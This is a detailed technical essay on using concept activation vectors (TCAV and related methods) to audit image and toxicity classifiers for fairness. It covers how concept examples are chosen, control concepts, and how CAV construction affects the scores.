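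The ping-pong result supports an earlier observation by Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, that a network very often classified pictures of Asian people dressed in red as ping-pong balls. They found this by inspecting individual images and could not say why the network had learned it. TCAV quantified the pattern for the whole class. It also showed that race had more influence in layers closer to the output, whereas stripes already influenced the zebra class in earlier layers.

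Some scores are harder to interpret. For fire engines, both red and green mattered, which Mucsányi and colleagues attribute to training photographs from countries with red or green fire engines. The green could also come from trees in the background, and a colour concept cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The method can work with few examples. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures of each concept from an image search engine and found that arms mattered more than the other concepts they tried. Earlier researchers had suspected that arms mattered because a network's generated picture of a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

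Kim and colleagues also tested a medical classifier that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. The grades run from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most severe). For grade 4, the signs doctors use scored high and an irrelevant sign scored low. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2 scored relatively high. The doctor the researchers consulted disagreed with the model on this sign and said she would like to tell it to give the sign less weight at grade 1.

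The researchers connect this finding to a known fault in the model, which often graded mild cases as 2 instead of 1. The finding does not explain this error by itself. A high score for grade 1 means that the aneurysms raise the grade 1 logit, which alone would make a grade of 1 more likely. To explain the error, a tester would also need to know how much the aneurysms raise the grade 2 logit on the same photographs. The case is still a good example for fairness tests to follow, because the doctor could compare the model's use of a sign with a standard that existed before the test.

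### What an auditor gains and has to assume

TCAV is practical for an auditor because it works on a trained network without retraining it. The auditor can choose any concept that examples can illustrate, including one the developers never considered. The result is one number for a whole class, so the auditor doesn't have to generalise from a few explained images. The code that Kim and colleagues published also includes an example with data other than images.

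An auditor needs access to the network's internal layers and gradients to run TCAV. Hartmann and colleagues, for example, could not have run it on the commercial services they audited. Developers can run it on their own models, and outsiders can run it on open ones such as Detoxify.

Because TCAV uses the gradient, it describes only the effect of small changes to the model's activations. It also treats the concept as a single straight direction, which is not always accurate. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list several exceptions in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. They conclude that whether a direction exists depends on the model, the layer, the exact definition of the feature and the data. They also list the sentiment of film reviews among the features found to be linear in some language models,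 which is encouraging for tests of toxicity classifiers.

A direction that represents a concept in one kind of image may not represent it in another. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) examined 46 vision models. They paired similar images that differed in a concept, such as clean and dirty carpets, and checked whether the differences between their representations pointed the same way. Within one kind of image, they found a consistent direction for cleanliness in 99.5% of cases, but when they applied that direction to another kind, such as from carpets to kitchens, it held in only 52%. For the change from dry to wet, the figures were 98% and 18%.

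An auditor who learns a concept vector for "female" from portraits and applies it to photographs of people in aprons could run into this problem. High accuracy on new portraits would not reveal it. Sonthalia and colleagues also note that a linear classifier may separate two sets well even when no consistent direction leads from one to the other.

### Dropping the straight line

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, explain why a network may not keep a concept on one side of a straight boundary. For example, a network that recognises tigers, zebras, lions and cows might place the four classes at the corners of a square, with tigers diagonally opposite zebras. A straight line can cut off any one corner, so the network can tell the animals apart. But no straight line separates tigers and zebras from lions and cows, so no CAV can represent stripes properly.

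Their alternative is to represent a concept as a region, which can have a curved boundary and consist of several separate clusters. Their score, TCAR, is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region. They compared it with the true share of images in each class that show the concept, according to human annotations:

| Data | Correlation of TCAR with the true share | Correlation of TCAV with the true share |
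|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Bird photographs | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAR does clearly better in this comparison, which measures how often a concept is present. TCAV is meant to measure whether the concept affects the logit. If every zebra photograph contained stripes and the network encoded them but did not use them in its decision, TCAR would still be close to 1. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) accordingly describe TCAR as an extension of concept detection. A fairness tester can use TCAR to check whether a layer encodes a concept that a CAV has missed, but would need another method to find out whether the classifier gives the concept more weight for some groups.

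Concept Gradient, the method of Bai and colleagues, keeps the focus on use. It replaces the linear classifier with a second neural network, *g*, which predicts the concept and can follow a curve. The tester usually makes *g* by taking a copy of the original network and training it further on concept labels. The direction towards the concept is then the gradient of *g*, which can differ from one input to the next:

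CG(*x*) = (∇*g*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*)) / ‖∇*g*(*x*)‖²

In this formula, *f* gives the class score and *x* is the activation at the chosen layer. A small step of size *t* along ∇*g* changes the score by about *t*(∇*g* · ∇*f*) and the concept by about *t*‖∇*g*‖². Dividing the first change by the second gives the change in the score per unit of the concept. If the concept is linear, ∇*g* points along the CAV everywhere, so the result has the same sign as the ordinary sensitivity and the TCAV score is the same.

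Bai and colleagues tested this on a small network trained to add up two concepts with known weights, where each concept was a sine curve of an input. Concept Gradient estimated the weights with a mean squared error of 0.0036, compared with 0.035 for CAVs at their best layer. Some of the gap may be due to scale, because a CAV always has length 1 whatever units the concept is in. They also ranked 112 attributes by importance for each image in a set of bird photographs. With Inception v3, Concept Gradient's top 30 included 98% of the attributes that the bird had, compared with 73% for TCAV. Here again, a method can score well by finding concepts that are present, even if the classifier doesn't use them, so the small network is better evidence about use.

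Concept Gradient is more flexible, but it requires enough labelled examples to train a neural network for each concept, whereas Kim and colleagues could test a new concept with 30 pictures and without changing any network. If the network trained for Concept Gradient predicts the concept poorly, its gradient will also point in the wrong direction.

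## Defining a concept with example texts

The table of expected sensitivities names concepts in words, but a CAV comes entirely from examples. Suppose a tester collects 100 gloomy comments, labels them "negative sentiment" and overlooks that most of them are about war. The CAV will point partly towards war, so the "negative sentiment" score will also reflect the classifier's sensitivity to war.

Researchers have taken example texts from four sources, and each adds something besides the concept:

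| Source | Main cost | What tends to come in with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Real texts chosen by hand | Finding, reading and labelling them | Topic, slang, and the groups that the texts mention |
| Templates filled from a word list | Choosing and filtering the words | The sentence form, and other meanings of the words |
| Topics found automatically | Working out what each topic means | Whatever helps the classifier predict the label |
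| Texts written by a language model | Writing instructions and checking the results | The model's habits and stereotypes |

### Real texts

The first test of this kind on an abuse classifier used real tweets. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) asked whether classifiers trained on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic would recognise the anti-Asian abuse that came with it. They trained RoBERTa classifiers on a collection of Wikipedia comments and a collection of tweets, and used two collections of pandemic tweets, East-Asian Prejudice and COVID-HATE, for the new abuse.

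They expected the answer to depend on how openly abusive a tweet was, so they sorted abusive tweets by hand as explicit or implicit. A tweet counted as explicit if it contained profanity, an insult or rudeness that a reader could recognise as abusive without knowing about the pandemic. The rest, such as "it is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus", counted as implicit. In COVID-HATE, 85% of the abusive tweets were explicit, compared with 8% of those they sorted from East-Asian Prejudice.

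The researchers defined each concept with a set of 100 tweets. One set contained explicit anti-Asian abuse, mostly from COVID-HATE, and two others contained implicit abuse, one from each pandemic collection. For each concept, they computed 1,000 CAVs, each from five of the 100 tweets, and averaged the resulting TCAV scores. They computed the scores on 2,000 random tweets, abusive or not.

The table shows these scores alongside each classifier's performance on the pandemic tweets, measured by F1. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are abusive with the share of abusive tweets that the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 1. A dash marks combinations the researchers did not test because the classifier had been trained on the same tweets.

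| Training data | TCAV score, explicit abuse | TCAV score, implicit abuse (East-Asian Prejudice) | TCAV score, implicit abuse (COVID-HATE) | AUC and F1 on East-Asian Prejudice (mostly implicit) | AUC and F1 on COVID-HATE (mostly explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older tweets | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.69, 0.29 | 0.73, 0.65 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.64, 0.27 | 0.74, 0.69 |
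| Wikipedia comments, explicit abuse only | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.58, 0.15 | 0.71, 0.56 |
| COVID-HATE | – | 0.35 | – | 0.86, 0.62 | – |
| East-Asian Prejudice | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.94, 0.74 | 0.82, 0.66 |

The older classifiers were sensitive to explicit abuse but barely sensitive to implicit abuse, and they did better on the mostly explicit collection. Only the classifier trained on East-Asian Prejudice was sensitive to both kinds, and it did well on both collections. A tester with a few hundred tweets could therefore have predicted roughly where the older classifiers would fail.

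The match is looser than it appears from the F1 scores. F1 falls when abuse is rarer, and 43% of the tweets in COVID-HATE were abusive, against 19% in East-Asian Prejudice. A classifier that caught 60% of the abuse and wrongly flagged 10% of the other tweets would have an F1 of 0.69 on the first and 0.59 on the second. AUC does not depend on how common abuse is, and the classifier trained on older tweets had similar AUCs on the two datasets (0.73 and 0.69). The COVID-HATE classifier also fits the method poorly, because it reached an AUC of 0.86 on mostly implicit data even though the researchers did not count its score of 0.35 as sensitivity to implicit abuse.

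It is also unclear which concept the explicit set represented. Among the 100 most frequent words in each collection's abusive texts, COVID-HATE shares swear words and other hateful words with both older collections, while East-Asian Prejudice shares no such words with them. The scores of 0.92 and 0.96 may therefore reflect swearing more than hostility to Asian people. A further set of 100 profane tweets with no target would have helped distinguish the two.

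Reading and sorting tweets takes time, but the sets are reusable. The researchers also used their explicit examples to score individual comments with a measure they called Degree of Explicitness, which helped them choose new training data.

### Templates filled from a word list

A tester can avoid much of this clutter by writing very short sentences that differ in one word. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi and colleagues took these words from the NRC-VAD lexicon, which gives human ratings of 20,000 English words for valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal and dominance. They used only the valence ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

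The researchers first kept words that occur mainly as adjectives in the British National Corpus, a large sample of English, and sorted them by frequency. They divided the valence scale at −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 into five levels: very negative, negative, neutral, positive and very positive. For each level, they picked by hand the 100 most frequent adjectives that can describe people. They put each adjective into the sentence "They are [word].", which gave 100 examples per level. Similar experiments with the full lexicon gave similar results, so the exact choice of adjectives probably mattered little.

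Without context, none of these sentences has a correct toxicity label, and even with context the label may be unclear. If "they" are singers, for example, the label depends on how a platform defines toxicity. Outcome measures therefore cannot use these sentences, but a concept-based test can, because it requires only each sentence's sentiment level, which comes from the lexicon.

The missing label is even an advantage. If the negative examples were all plainly toxic, their CAV would point towards toxicity itself, and a high score would show only that the toxicity logit rises in the direction of toxic comments.

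The same design works for a named group if the tester replaces "They" with an identity term, and it also works with other lexicons. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) used a lexicon that rates how strongly words express particular emotions. For the concept of describing a protected group with disgust or anger, they kept adjectives, past-tense verbs and past participles rated at least 0.5 for intensity, which left 368 words.

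A word list can still mix concepts that a tester wants to separate. The anger category in that lexicon includes both "infuriated" and "abhorrent", but "They are infuriated" describes how people feel, while "They are abhorrent" condemns them. The sadness category includes both "crushed" and "pathetic", so a classifier that responds only to contempt could get a high score for sadness. Before using a category, a tester should read each word in the sentence it will complete and split the list if the words express different concepts.

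Templates also cover few of the ways people write. The sentiment study used a single grammatical construction and leaves open whether the results would hold for others. Someone can express dislike with "I can't stand them" or with sarcasm, and a CAV built from "They are [word]." may not point in the same direction as one built from examples like these.

### Topics found automatically

Testers who hand-pick texts and templates find only the concepts they thought of. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* that examples people choose may also encode confirmation bias. Their alternative, which needs no concept labels, searches the classifier's activations for a small set of directions that together carry enough information to reproduce its decisions. The search also favours directions that differ from one another and that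 each lie close to a consistent group of text segments.

They measure success with a completeness score:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the classifier − accuracy of guessing)

The researchers tried this on a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with about 90% accuracy. Using segments of ten consecutive words, they found four concepts that together had a completeness of 0.97. If guessing is right half the time, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 0.89 from the four concepts alone.

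Someone has to read the segments closest to a concept to see what it means. The most frequent words in the first concept included "worst", "awful" and "waste". The second was also negative, but its frequent words were ones such as "not", "even" and "doesn't". The fourth contained praise, such as "excellent" and "wonderful". The third was harder to name. Yeh and colleagues thought it concerned the plot without directly praising or criticising the film, although its frequent words included "love" and "good".

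They then added five segments from one concept at a time to the end of every test review. Positive reviews had an average score of 0.516 before this. The average fell to 0.103 with the first concept and 0.364 with the second, and rose to 0.594 with the third and 0.678 with the fourth. The concepts clearly influenced the classifier, but none of them is simply "negative sentiment". A tester who wanted to know whether the classifier uses negative sentiment would have to decide whether that meant the first concept, the second or both.

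Newer work uses a language model to name the discovered concepts. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) has the model summarise, in at most ten words, what the segments that most activate a concept have in common. The prompt also allows the answer "No relation found", which is sensible because a language model could probably invent a theme for almost any list. For a fairness test, automatic discovery seems most useful as a first step, since it may find a concept that nobody had listed. The tester can then build a cleaner set of examples for that concept.

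### Texts written by a language model

Language models can also write the examples, which takes little effort and gives more variety than a template. Most recent methods come from research on language models' own activations, but people testing classifiers can use them too.

One approach is to write matched pairs of sentences that are identical except for the word that carries the concept. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) prompts a model to write such pairs and to vary the grammar, professions and subject areas from pair to pair, so that the direction does not depend on one kind of sentence. The model is also instructed to avoid loaded or stereotyping content. This rule is hard to follow in a toxicity test, where the tester may need hostile sentences.

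Researchers can also generate many texts and discard the weak ones. In *Persona Matters* (2026), a model answered 20 questions under instructions to show a trait or its opposite. A second model scored the answers, and the researchers kept those that reached at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a similar procedure for 240 character traits. The researchers kept a trait only if the texts for and against it differed clearly in score.

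This filter depends on the scoring model. If that model tends to rate sentences about Muslims as more negative, more of them will remain in the negative set, and the CAV will contain some of the bias the tester is looking for. Counting how often each group appears at each sentiment level would reveal the problem.

When the system under test is a language model, the wording around each example matters too. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) reports that this wording was as important for concept vectors as any other step the researchers controlled. Wording that defined the concept worked much better than a short question or no added wording. This does not apply to classifiers such as Detoxify, which take only the comment as input.

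### Entangled concepts

The examples may share more than the tester intended, whatever their source. Tong and Kagal (2020), in *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, point out that a concept in TCAV is really a bag of concepts. Pictures of men, for example, may also contain white shirts and office backgrounds. They collected 100 pictures for each gender from an image search, and most of the people were white. The gender concepts scored higher for "volleyball player" but not for "basketball player", because they were measuring race along with gender.

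Entanglement can also come from the network's training data, so choosing examples carefully does not always prevent it. For *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson and colleagues generated versions of a dataset of coloured shapes. In one version, every colour, shape and texture combined equally often. In another, only triangles could be red. They then tested the class "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. Only stripes and triangles scored high across several layers with the first version, but red did too with the second. Yet the network made no mistakes on the 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network was using red.

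A similar result could easily mislead someone testing a toxicity classifier. If most of the training comments about religion were hostile, a CAV for religion might point partly towards hostility. The score for religion would then be high even if the topic alone had no effect.

As a check, Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing CAVs by their cosine similarity. For two vectors of length 1, this is the dot product. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and −1 means opposite directions. In the balanced data, the CAVs for red and triangle showed no positive association. Their similarity rose slightly when only triangles could be red. When red and triangles always appeared together, it came close to the similarity between different CAVs for the same concept.

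CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often had negative similarities. The CAV for red, for instance, also represented "not blue" and "not green". In a sentiment test, one would expect the CAVs for "negative" and "very negative" to be similar, and both to differ from the CAV for "very positive". The tester should also compare them with CAVs for concepts they might capture by mistake, such as profanity, religion and the names of the groups. If the CAV for negative sentiment is closer to the one for profanity than to one built from another set of negative sentences, its score should not be labeled "negative sentiment".

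### Dependence on the example set

Two testers may also collect reasonable examples of the same concept and get different directions. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed CAVs for the same network from two collections of labelled photographs, covering 32 concepts such as "ceiling" and "bag". The CAVs separated images with the concept from images without it fairly well, with an average AUC above 0.85. But the two CAVs for a concept were almost at right angles on average, with a mean cosine similarity of only 0.078.

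A small difference in direction between two CAVs can change the score. The two CAVs in the toy zebra example had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 but gave different scores.

The COVID-19 study shows something similar in text. Its two sets of implicit anti-Asian abuse followed the same rule, but the Wikipedia classifier scored 0.00 for one and 0.32 for the other. The choice of tweets within a set also mattered. The 1,000 scores behind the average of 0.32 had a standard deviation of 0.44, which is close to the maximum for scores between 0 and 1 with that average, so most were probably near 0 or near 1, depending on which five tweets went into the CAV. The average does not describe such a concept well, and it would make sense to read the tweets behind the high scores to see what they share.

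Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend examples that resemble the network's training data. When Tong and Kagal reused a collection of portraits, it worked poorly for full-body photographs. This advice counts against templates, which give the tester more control but are less realistic, since few people post a comment that consists only of "They are terrible." The best protection is probably to build one CAV from templates and another from real comments of the same sentiment, then compare their directions and scores. A finding that appears with only one of them may result from the choice of examples.

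Ramaswamy and colleagues also advise using only concepts that a network can learn easily. They found many concepts were harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. For example, one explanation of the class "bathroom" relied on toilets, showers and bathtubs, all of which were harder to recognise than bathrooms. Sarcasm may well be harder to learn than toxicity.

The reference examples need as much care as the concept examples when the CAV comes from a linear classifier. Nicolson and colleagues tested whether a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, used the signs that doctors use. With random images as the reference, the linear classifiers for these signs were only 50–65% accurate. With images that lacked the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but CAVs with opposite meanings, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were often the most similar to each other,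 perhaps because they shared reference images. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs could produce meaningful TCAV scores, although many of the scores looked convincing. Those scores agreed across layers, and the irregular signs scored high for cancer, as a doctor would expect.

Adding more random texts does not solve this. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) showed in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that a CAV settles on a fixed direction as the number of random examples grows, and confirmed this on a film review classifier with sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. But their result keeps the concept examples fixed, so if those are biased, the CAV settles on a biased direction.

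### Disagreement between layers

A network represents a concept differently at each layer, and the scores for the concept's influence may conflict between layers. In one of Nicolson and colleagues' networks, a linear classifier detected shapes with more than 93% accuracy at every layer they tested. Yet the concept of a cross had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative one at the next. The classifier was accurate at both layers, so its accuracy is no reason to prefer one result over the other.

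They measure such conflicts with a layer consistency score. If *p* is the share of layers at which a concept scores above the average for random CAVs, the consistency is

|2(*p* − 0.5)|

A concept that scores above the random average at four of five layers has a consistency of |2(0.8 − 0.5)| = 0.6. Consistency is 0 if the layers split evenly. Average consistency was 0.84 for the coloured shapes and 0.87 for a network trained on ordinary photographs, but 23% of the concept and class pairs for the shapes and 14% for the photographs had a consistency of 0.5 or less.

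The sentiment and COVID-19 studies each used a single layer, the final representation of the CLS token, so they could not detect disagreement between layers. A tester should compute CAVs at several layers and report all the scores. The tester should also choose the layer before seeing the results, since choosing afterwards often makes it possible to pick one that gives the expected answer.

### Control concepts

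A tester can check the procedure by including concepts whose correct scores are already known. In the COVID-19 study, a set of random tweets scored 0.00 for all five classifiers, as it should have. A set of harmless tweets about the pandemic also scored 0.00 for all five, so words such as "covid" probably did not produce the high scores for explicit abuse.

As controls for sentiment, Nejadgholi and colleagues used random tweets, which again scored 0 for every label, and the same template filled with swear words. They included swear words because Detoxify's developers had warned that the classifier reacts strongly to profanity. The profanity concept scored 0.88 for Toxicity, 0.89 for Insult, 0.75 for Obscene and 0.70 for Sexual Explicit. The neutral and positive adjectives, which used the same sentence form as the negative ones, scored 0 for every label, so the form alone was not raising the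 scores.

The profanity concept scored only 0.01 for Identity Attack and 0 for Threat. Neither label therefore had a control that scored high, so for these labels a sentiment score of 0 is weaker evidence. Sentences with violent verbs would be an obvious control for Threat.

Even with good controls, a score of 0 is ambiguous. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko list three possible causes: the concept was absent from the training data, it was present but irrelevant to the label, or the examples have too little in common. To demonstrate the last cause, the sentiment study mixed the very negative and very positive sentences into one deliberately incoherent concept and compared it with the negative sentences:

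| Concept | Average rise in toxicity probability when added to a tweet | TCAV score for Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| Very negative and very positive, mixed | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Adding the mixed sentences to random tweets raised the probability almost as much as adding the negative ones did. This is expected from averaging, because very negative sentences raised it by 0.22 and very positive ones lowered it by 0.01. But the mixed concept had a TCAV score close to 0. Adding a concept's examples to real comments is therefore a useful check before concluding from a score of 0 that the classifier ignores them.

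Random examples do not always score 0 either. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues trained linear classifiers to find their CAVs, whereas the two earlier studies averaged the examples' representations. Their random concepts scored 0.5 for one abuse classifier and 0.7 for two others, with standard deviations of 0.4. A score of 0.7 for negative emotion would not have shown that those two classifiers used the concept, so every test needs its own random control, computed the same way as the concept's score.

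## What the score measures and how to test its significance

Random texts scored 0 in the 2022 text studies but not in the 2023 one, most likely because the researchers built their CAVs differently. The same sentences, classifier and test comments can score 0 with one kind of CAV and 1 with another, so interpreting a score requires knowing which kind the tester used.

### Three ways to build a CAV

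Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the concept examples from random ones, and use its weights. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, the original code by default uses a support vector machine, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Logistic regression is a common alternative.

Nejadgholi and colleagues first tried a trained classifier in their COVID-19 study. The choice of random texts affected the results so much that they were not reproducible. The researchers therefore left out the random texts and averaged the representations *r* of the *n* concept texts:

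*v* = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*

This plain average was more stable, and Nejadgholi and colleagues used it again in the sentiment study.

The third method subtracts the average representation of the random texts from that of the concept texts. Schnoor and colleagues call this difference of means PatternCAV and show that the FastCAV method gives the same direction with a different length. *E-TCAV* uses SignalCAV, a formula based on covariance, because it is less affected by noise and by the scale of the activations. When texts have only two labels, concept and non-concept, SignalCAV also reduces to the difference of means.

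A trained CAV and a difference of means can give sensitivities with opposite signs. In a toy representation of two numbers, *p* and *q*, longer comments raise both by the same amount, and negative sentiment adds 1 to *p* only. Subtracting *q* from *p* cancels out the length, so a linear classifier can separate the two sets perfectly with *p* − *q*, and its CAV points along (1, −1). If length is similar on average in both sets, the difference of means is (1, 0). If the toxicity logit is *p* + 2*q*, making a comment more negative raises the logit by 1, and the difference of means correctly gives a sensitivity of 1. The trained CAV gives 1 − 2 = −1 (before scaling it to length 1), because a step along it also lowers *q*, which negative sentiment doesn't affect.

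In practice the two directions are often close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them in two language models, Llama and Qwen. For compassion, the mean cosine similarity was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 in Qwen, where honest and dishonest examples were harder to separate.

The difference of means can also miss a concept. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared how well different directions separated new examples in language models. A trained method's AUC was higher than that of the difference of means by 0.002 in 54 easy cases and by 0.117 in 22 hard cases. The failures were concentrated in a few concepts, including deception and the severity of threats, so they could affect tests of a Threat label.

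These comparisons mostly concern how well a direction separates texts, and the toy example shows that good separation doesn't guarantee the right sensitivity. The difference of means seems the better default for a fairness test, with a trained CAV as a check. If the two methods give conflicting scores, the tester should find out why before reporting either.

### What a plain average does with a linear head

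The following analysis is original and comes from neither 2022 paper, though it uses only their definitions. Suppose the classifier has a linear head, with weights *w* and a constant *b*:

*h*(*r*) = *w* · *r* + *b*

The gradient of this logit is *w* for every comment. With a plain average as the CAV, the sensitivity is therefore

*S* = *w* · *v* = (*w* · *r*₁ + … + *w* · *r*ₙ) / *n*

Each *w* · *r* is the logit of one concept text minus *b*, which gives

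*S* = (mean logit of the concept texts) − *b*

This result does not depend on the test comment, so all test comments have the same sensitivity. Each run therefore scores either 0 or 1, depending only on whether the concept texts' mean logit is above *b*.

For the difference of means, *b* cancels out:

*S* = (mean logit of the concept texts) − (mean logit of the random texts)

Suppose that *b* is −2 and that the mean logits are −1 for negative sentences, −3 for neutral ones and −4 for random texts:

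| Concept | Mean logit | Sensitivity, plain average | Score | Sensitivity, difference of means | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | −1 | −1 − (−2) = +1 | 1 | −1 − (−4) = +3 | 1 |
| Neutral | −3 | −3 − (−2) = −1 | 0 | −3 − (−4) = +1 | 1 |
| Random | −4 | −4 − (−2) = −2 | 0 | about 0 | 0 or 1 |

The neutral sentences' score goes from 0 to 1, although neither the sentences nor the classifier changed. Both scores are correct, but the difference of means compares neutral sentences with ordinary texts, while the plain average compares them with *b*, the logit of an all-zero representation.

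No real text is likely to have such a representation. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) reports that the activations of BERT, RoBERTa's predecessor, and of GPT-2 are offset from zero in a consistent direction. A plain average includes this offset along with the concept. In the example, the offset contributes −2 to every concept's sensitivity, so the total is above zero for the negative sentences (−2 + 3 = 1) and below zero for the neutral ones (−2 + 1 = −1). Subtracting the average of the random texts removes the offset.

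This would explain why random concepts scored 0 in the 2022 studies. If random tweets have a mean logit well below *b*, their score is 0 in every run. In the original design, a random concept is one batch of random examples contrasted with another. The two batches differ only by chance, so the sensitivity is as likely positive as negative. With a linear head, about half the runs score 0 and half score 1, so the average is about 0.5.

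It also changes what a score of 0 means. The COVID-19 study listed possible causes of a score of 0, such as a concept absent from the training data, but with a difference of means these would tend to produce scores around 0.5. With a plain average, a concept can score 0 just because its texts have low logits, even if those logits are higher than those of ordinary comments. A score of 0 can also mean that the concept lowers the logit, since only positive sensitivities count.

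The analysis also suggests that averaging alone could explain why the mixture of very negative and very positive sentences scored almost 0 in the sentiment study. The researchers attributed the score to incoherence. Suppose every negative sentence has a logit of −1, while half of the mixture has a logit of 0 and half a logit of −5. The mean probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.27 and 0.25, but the mean logits are −1 and −2.5. If *b* is −2, the negative sentences score 1 and the mixture scores 0.

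The threshold at *b* is a serious problem for comparisons between groups. If sentences about two groups have mean logits of −1.9 and −2.1, the groups score 1 and 0, which looks like complete inequality. With mean logits of −1.9 and 5, both groups score 1, which looks like equal treatment. The tester should therefore report the sensitivities themselves as well as the share that is positive.

### How well this fits the published scores

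RoBERTa's standard classifier head is not linear, because its hidden layer passes 768 numbers through an S-shaped curve before the final weighted sum. The gradient therefore differs between comments, and the analysis is only an approximation.

The published standard deviations give a rough idea of how good it is. If every run scored exactly 0 or 1, an average score of *m* would have a standard deviation of √(*m*(1 − *m*)). The table compares this with some of the values from the two 2022 studies:

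| Classifier and label | Concept | Average score | Reported standard deviation | If every run scored 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments, abuse | Implicit abuse (COVID-HATE) | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Older tweets, abuse | Explicit abuse | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| COVID-HATE, abuse | General hate | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Detoxify, Toxicity | Negative sentiment | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| Detoxify, Toxicity | Very negative sentiment | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.34 |

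In the first two rows, most runs must have scored close to 0 or 1, as the approximation predicts. Nejadgholi and colleagues also found that the choice of test comments had little effect on the scores, which makes sense if the gradient is nearly the same for every comment. The last row doesn't fit the approximation, because nearly every run there must have scored about 0.87, meaning that roughly one tweet in eight had a negative sensitivity.

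A direct check would be to repeat the sentiment test on Detoxify with the same sentences and tweets, once with plain averages and once with differences of means, and to record the gradient for each tweet. If the gradients point in almost the same direction, the head is nearly linear for this purpose. If concepts that scored 0 with a plain average score high with a difference of means, the offset caused those zeros. Nejadgholi and colleagues have published their code and data, so the experiment would take little work.

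The original finding for neutral sentiment may well hold. Adding neutral sentences to tweets raised the average toxicity probability by 0.01, while adding random tweets raised it by 0.03. This suggests that the classifier rated the neutral sentences as no more toxic than ordinary text, in which case a difference of means would not give them a high score either.

### Reading 0, 0.5 and 1

The same number can have several meanings, depending on the CAV:

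| Score | Difference of means | Plain average, if the head is nearly linear |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | A step from random texts towards the concept raises the logit for almost every test comment | The concept texts' mean logit is above *b* |
| Near 0.5 | The step raises the logit for about half of the comments, or for nearly all of them in about half of the runs | The mean logit is so close to *b* that runs disagree |
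| Near 0 | The step lowers the logit for almost every comment or leaves it unchanged | The mean logit is below *b*, as it may be for harmless, neutral or even mildly toxic texts |

The score for a trained CAV can be interpreted in the same ways as the score for a difference of means, but the CAV's direction may include changes that the concept itself does not cause.

An average score of 0.5 is ambiguous. If every run scores about 0.5, the concept raises the logit in some contexts and lowers it in others, which could be an important finding. If half of the runs score 0 and half score 1, the test has failed to establish a direction. A list or histogram of the individual scores shows the difference. In the 2023 study, which used trained CAVs, the random concepts had standard deviations of 0.4, so many of their runs probably scored near 0 or 1.

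Schnoor and colleagues also point out that the score counts a sensitivity of exactly 0 the same way as a negative one. If a concept has no effect on half of the comments and a positive effect on the other half, it scores 0.5 and looks neutral. A tester can avoid this by reporting the shares of positive, zero and negative sensitivities separately.

### Why more random texts may not steady the score

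Wenkmann and Garreau (ICML 2026) measured a CAV's variability by adding up the variances of its components. They proved that for logistic regression, support vector machines and differences of means, this total falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. Ten times as many examples give a tenth of the variance, or about a third of the standard deviation.

When the CAV is a difference of means, its variance falls as 1/*N*, because the concept average is fixed and the average of *N* independent random texts has 1/*N* of the variance of a single text. Any one comment's sensitivity is the CAV multiplied by a fixed gradient, so its variance also falls as 1/*N*.

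The TCAV score may behave differently because it uses only the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose 60% of the test comments have clearly positive sensitivities, 20% have clearly negative ones, and the remaining 20% have a true sensitivity of exactly 0. More random texts bring the estimates for this last 20% closer to 0, but the sign of each estimate is still random. The errors do not average out across comments either, because all comments in a run share one CAV. If the borderline comments have similar gradients, their estimates all switch sign together and the score jumps between 0.6 and 0.8. A small but nonzero sensitivity is less of a problem, because the sign of its estimate will be stable with enough random texts.

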